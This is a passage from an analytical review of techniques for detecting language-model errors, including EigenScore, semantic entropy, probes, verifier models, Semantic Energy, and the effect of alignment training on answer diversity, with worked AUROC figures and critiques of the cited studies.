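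Kossen and colleagues then compared their entropy probes with probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. On the datasets used for training, the average difference in AUROC ranged from 2.0 points in favour of the correctness probes to 2.8 in favour of the entropy probes, depending on the model. On datasets left out of training, the entropy probes scored higher for every model, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. They still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. The researchers did not test EigenScore.

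*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) later changed the training target, setting the cut-off between high and low entropy at the median for the training questions. If the samples agree completely on more than half of these questions, the median is zero, and the probe learns only to predict whether all ten samples will agree. The paper also combines sampled semantic entropy with a probe for correctness, which adds almost no computation once the samples exist.

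Even a perfect entropy probe would have the same weaknesses as semantic entropy. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 58 for semantic entropy from five samples on TruthfulQA, compared with 77 to 92 for probes. A perfect entropy probe would also score 58, so on questions like these it would avoid the extra sampling but detect few errors.

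## Questions on which every sample agrees

The appendix by Chen and colleagues includes two questions on which all ten answers sampled from LLaMA-7B were the same. The model correctly answered "electors" when asked what the German princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor were called, but wrongly answered "the detroit red wings" when asked which team has won the most Stanley Cups. Both questions have an EigenScore of −2.63, so a user would accept both answers. A user of any of the four other scores in the appendix would also accept both.

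| Score | "electors" (right) | "the detroit red wings" (wrong) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.361 | 0.366 | 0.535 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.153 |
| Lexical similarity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.489 |
| SelfCheckGPT, comparing embeddings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.168 |
| EigenScore | −2.63 | −2.63 | −1.74 |

The same question and tokens always produce the same hidden state, so ten copies of one answer have identical embeddings, with no distance or angle between them. Using another layer, a sentence encoder or a different function of the spread would not help, because the ten vectors would still be identical.

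The vectors differ between the two questions, and a single embedding may well contain information about whether an answer is true. But when every sample agrees, EigenScore ranks answers only by the length of their embeddings. Doubling the length would raise the score of a unanimous question by 0.06, and the scores of the two cases above differ by 0.003. Chen and colleagues do not report whether length is related to correctness.

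### Errors that survive fifteen samples

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a mistake repeated in every sample a self-consistent error. They start from the model's greedy answer, produced by always taking the most likely token. If a judging model marks that answer wrong, they draw 15 more at temperature 0.5 and check the answers for entailment in both directions. They call the error self-consistent if all 16 answers mean the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise.

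The temperature affects which errors appear in every sample. Suppose again that an answer depends on one token, and that the model gives one option a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. All 15 samples contain the likelier token about 40% of the time at temperature 0.5, but 3.5% at temperature 1.

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors for nine instruction-trained models from the Qwen2.5 series (3 to 72 billion parameters) and the Llama 3 series (1 to 70 billion). The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training. The count could stay level even if the questions behind it change, because a larger model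 could learn some of these answers while becoming surer of wrong ones that a smaller model only guessed at.

If self-consistent errors stay level while the others fall, they make up a growing share of the total, and this lowers the best AUROC that any measure of agreement can reach. Let u be the share of wrong answers that are unanimous and v the share of right answers that are. A unanimous wrong answer ties with a unanimous right one and ranks below every other right answer. Even if the score orders all the remaining pairs perfectly, its AUROC cannot exceed

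(1 − u) + uv/2

Suppose that 80% of right answers are unanimous and that a small model makes 100 errors, 20 of them unanimous. The highest possible AUROC is then 0.88. If a larger model makes only 50 errors but 20 are still unanimous, the maximum drops to 0.76. A score based on agreement is therefore less able to detect the larger model's errors, even though that model is more accurate.

### Four kinds of detector

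Tan and colleagues then tested how well existing methods detect each kind of error. For each model and dataset they built two test sets, one in which every error was self-consistent and one in which every error was inconsistent. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones. Llama-3.1-70B judged the answers, and a manual check of 300 found only one disagreement with its judgments.

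The first detector averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The second, P(True), asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as the confidence score. The third, semantic entropy, is computed from ten answers sampled at temperature 0.5 and represents the methods based on agreement. The fourth is a probe, a small neural network trained on labelled answers to detect errors from the last token's hidden state. Training and testing the probe on different datasets shows whether it generalises.

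The table averages the AUROCs, as percentages, over both datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | 56.3 | 75.4 |
| P(True) | 66.4 | 78.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 46.3 | 88.2 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 74.9 | 88.6 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 80.7 | 90.9 |

Semantic entropy nearly matches the probes on inconsistent errors but does worse than chance on self-consistent ones. The test sets make this almost inevitable, because an entailment test selected the self-consistent errors for agreement among their samples. The score falls below 50, the chance level, because the samples for some right answers disagree, which gives those answers higher entropy than the errors.

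The drop for P(True) and the probes is more informative because neither method compares samples. It suggests that self-consistent errors also resemble right answers inside the model. Still, a probe trained on the same dataset reaches 80.7, so the hidden state of a single answer contains evidence about these errors. EigenScore uses the same kind of hidden state but discards nearly all of this evidence because it measures only how the ten vectors differ.

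Tan and colleagues cite EigenScore among consistency-based methods but do not test it. Its AUROC on their data is hard to predict from semantic entropy's, because their definition requires the answers to agree only in meaning, not in wording. Both scores have the same problem with errors that the model repeats word for word.

### Adding a second model

Feature clipping is meant to make a model's sampled answers differ from one another. Tan and colleagues instead consult a second model, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

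They run the question and the first model's answer through a second model, called the verifier, and train another probe on the verifier's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes:

score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (verifier's probe)

λ is chosen on separate validation data. The verifier generates no text, so the method needs only one pass through it, whereas methods that compare sampled answers from two models need 10 to 20 extra answers per question.

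Averaged as in the table, the combination raises the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 74.9 to 82.8 when the probes are trained on the other dataset, and from 80.7 to 86.4 when they are trained on the same one. Most of the verifiers were larger than the models they checked, so part of the gain may come from using a more knowledgeable model. A test with different verifiers for Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ supports this explanation. The 7B model's own probe had an AUROC of 82.5.

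| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.3 | 83.6 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.3 | 84.5 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 87.4 | 87.9 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.9 | 86.9 | 1.00 |

The small verifiers add one or two points. With the 72B verifier, the best weighting gives the first model's hidden states zero weight. The verifier's probe needs only the text of the answer, so this version would work even when the answering model is closed. But someone who can run a 70B model could also have it answer the question. Tan and colleagues do not compare their probe with checking whether the two models' answers agree.

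### Evidence in the tokens of a repeated answer

A model can give the same answer every time and still assign some tokens a lower probability than others. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) therefore records the average token log-probability alongside semantic entropy, because it could in principle catch errors on which all the samples agree. The 56.3 in the tests by Tan and colleagues suggests that log-probability alone catches few of these errors.

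Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, use logits instead of probabilities. The softmax, which converts logits to probabilities, discards their overall level. Two candidate tokens with logits of 10 and 5 get the same probabilities as two with logits of 20 and 15, about 99.3% and 0.7%. Ma and colleagues suspect that this level indicates how much relevant text the model saw in training. They define a token's energy as the negative of its logit, average it over the tokens of each answer, and add up the averages within each group of answers that share a meaning. Higher energy indicates more uncertainty.

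EigenScore was tested separately on questions whose sampled answers all fell into one group. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC is exactly 50. The table shows how often the unanimous answer was wrong and the AUROC of EigenScore. The error rates are derived from the reported precision-recall figures. Chinese SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions in Chinese.

| Model and questions | Wrong answers | AUROC of semantic energy |
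|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 44% | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 25% | 62.1 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese SimpleQA | 23% | 58.9 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 14% | 65.8 |

Complete agreement is a much better sign of a right answer in some settings than in others. With Qwen3-8B on the Chinese questions, answers on which every sample agrees are right only slightly more than half the time.

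The logits help somewhat, but Ma and colleagues compare them only with semantic entropy, which cannot rank these questions. A comparison with ordinary token probabilities would show whether the level of the logits adds anything. Ma and colleagues also concede that the usual training objective does not determine the size of the logits, so the resemblance to a physical energy is only approximate.

### Answer diversity after alignment training

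A base model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, often called alignment training. In the preprint *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) argues that this training makes a model's answers so similar that sampling them reveals little about its uncertainty.

Liu drew ten answers at temperature 1 to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA. On 40.0% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one semantic group, so semantic entropy had an AUROC of 50 by definition. On those same questions, the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, measured on one greedy answer, had an AUROC of 60.3. With about 316 questions, the standard error is roughly three points, so this is better than chance but still weak.

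The main evidence that instruction training is responsible comes from comparing the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen3-14B on the first 200 questions. The base model's sampled answers formed a single group on 1.0% of questions and averaged 9.26 groups per question, compared with 28.5% and 3.58 for the instruction-trained model. Both versions stored their weights at four-bit precision, so precision cannot explain the difference. Among other instruction-trained models, the single-group rate was 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B, so the effect varies greatly between models.

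Changing the number of samples or the temperature did not remove the effect. Using three samples instead of ten raised the rate across all 790 questions from 40.0% to 46.3%. In a smaller test with 50 questions and five samples each, the rate fell from 62% at temperature 0.3 to 38% at temperature 1.5.

Liu measured two families of models whose developers had released the intermediate versions, to find which stage of training was responsible. The first stage after the base model is supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and the next is preference training, which makes the model favour answers that people or other models rated more highly. Tulu-3's last stage also included reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

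| Stage | Zephyr: single-group rate | Zephyr: mean groups | Tulu-3: single-group rate | Tulu-3: mean groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0% | 9.28 | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Preference training | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.5% | 9.31 |

These numbers only weakly support Liu's conclusion that preference training is the main cause. The rise from 1.5% to 4.0% in Zephyr is a difference of five questions out of 200. The mean number of groups fell by about the same amount in both stages. In Tulu-3, preference training increased the number of groups, and the final model did not differ significantly from the base model. Qwen3-14B showed by far the largest effect, but its developers did not release a version from between the two stages.

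Liu also proposes that preference training makes whole answers more alike while leaving much of the uncertainty about individual tokens intact. In Zephyr, token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 0.776 in the final one, which is 66% of its original value. But the mean number of groups kept 86% of its original value, so by these measures the variety of whole answers fell less. (With ten samples, the number of groups cannot exceed ten, which may hide some of the loss.)

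### How the grouping affects the result

A larger weakness is that Liu's "semantic clusters" are mainly groups of similarly spelled answers. The program lists every pair of adjacent characters in each answer and merges two answers if at least 40% of the distinct pairs found in either answer appear in both. "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Lyon" share 74%, so they would count as having the same meaning. When Liu grouped answers by entailment instead, only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions had a single group, compared with 28.5% by spelling.

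Grouping answers by embeddings moves the rate the other way, to 79% on the 790 questions. Liu takes this to mean that the spelling measure understates the problem, and argues that entailment separates long answers that agree on the main point but add different details. The true rate could therefore lie almost anywhere between these figures. For Mistral-7B, the rate was 1.0% by spelling on 200 questions and 78% by embeddings on 50. A second embedding model gave 92% on the same 50, but the numbers of groups the two models found per question had a correlation of only 0.03.

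The preprint also contradicts itself on how the threshold affects the single-group rate. Its main text reports that the rate rises from 28% to 55% as the required overlap in spelling increases from 0.3 to 0.5, but its appendix reports that the rate falls. With fixed samples the rate cannot rise, because a stricter requirement can split groups but not merge them.

The single-group rate also depends on the length of the answers. Liu stopped the model after 40 tokens in the main experiment. When Liu allowed up to 200 tokens on 50 of the questions, the rate fell from 32% to 8%. Answers under the 40-token limit averaged 27 words, which suggests that the limit cut many of them off. The opening words of an answer are probably more uniform than the rest.

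Other research supports parts of the argument. As Liu notes, Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human feedback reduces the variety of a model's output. *The Confidence Manifold* grouped five samples per question by entailment and reported a mean semantic entropy on TruthfulQA of 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. When entropy is computed from counts, four matching answers and one different answer give 0.500, so the samples in that study mostly agreed too. However, the study did not compare models before and after alignment training.

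A model is especially likely to repeat its errors on TruthfulQA because the benchmark targets common misconceptions. Alignment training may increase the number of unanimous errors, but comparing sampled answers still works for instruction-trained models on other questions. Semantic entropy averaged 88.2 on the inconsistent errors that Tan and colleagues collected from TriviaQA and SciQ.

### The same meaning in different words

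When all ten answers agree in meaning but not in wording, semantic entropy is zero if the entailment model puts them into one group, but EigenScore still rises with each new wording. About six wordings of the same answer can be enough for EigenScore to flag it as a hallucination.

Questions whose sampled answers differ in wording but agree in meaning could be common. In Liu's data, 322 of the 790 questions had several groups of answers by spelling but only one by embeddings. On such questions, EigenScore would have an advantage over semantic entropy if models vary their wording more when they are wrong, and a disadvantage if they vary it more when they are right.

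The examples from Chen and colleagues suggest a disadvantage, but they are too few to be conclusive. Two right answers that varied in wording, "substitute" and the mix of "england" and "britain", both score higher than two unanimous wrong ones, the Detroit Red Wings and Freddie Mercury. EigenScore therefore ranks each of these right answers as more likely to be wrong than either of the wrong ones.

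Tan's team, Ma's team and Liu did not compute EigenScore on questions whose sampled answers had one meaning but several wordings. The nearest test is Liu's experiment with SINdex, which weights each group of answers by their similarity. When all the answers fall into one group, this weight makes the score rise as the wording becomes more varied. On the questions that Liu classed as having one embedding group, SINdex had an AUROC of 46.3, which gives no sign that variation in wording tracks error. But there were only about 67 such questions, so the standard error is around seven points. SINdex also uses embeddings from a separate encoder and an entropy formula, so the result does not apply directly to the log-determinant of hidden states.

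Another result from the same preprint is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. A score that averages the embedding distance between the greedy answer and five samples, without grouping them, had an AUROC of 58.8 on all 790 questions, compared with 54.2 for the entropy over embedding groups. Differences within the groups may account for some of this gap. Liu states that sampling-based methods score 50 or less on the questions with one group, but gives no separate figure for the average-distance score.

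Even a clear correlation between wording and error might only reflect answer length, which distorted EigenScore's results in tests by Janiak and colleagues.
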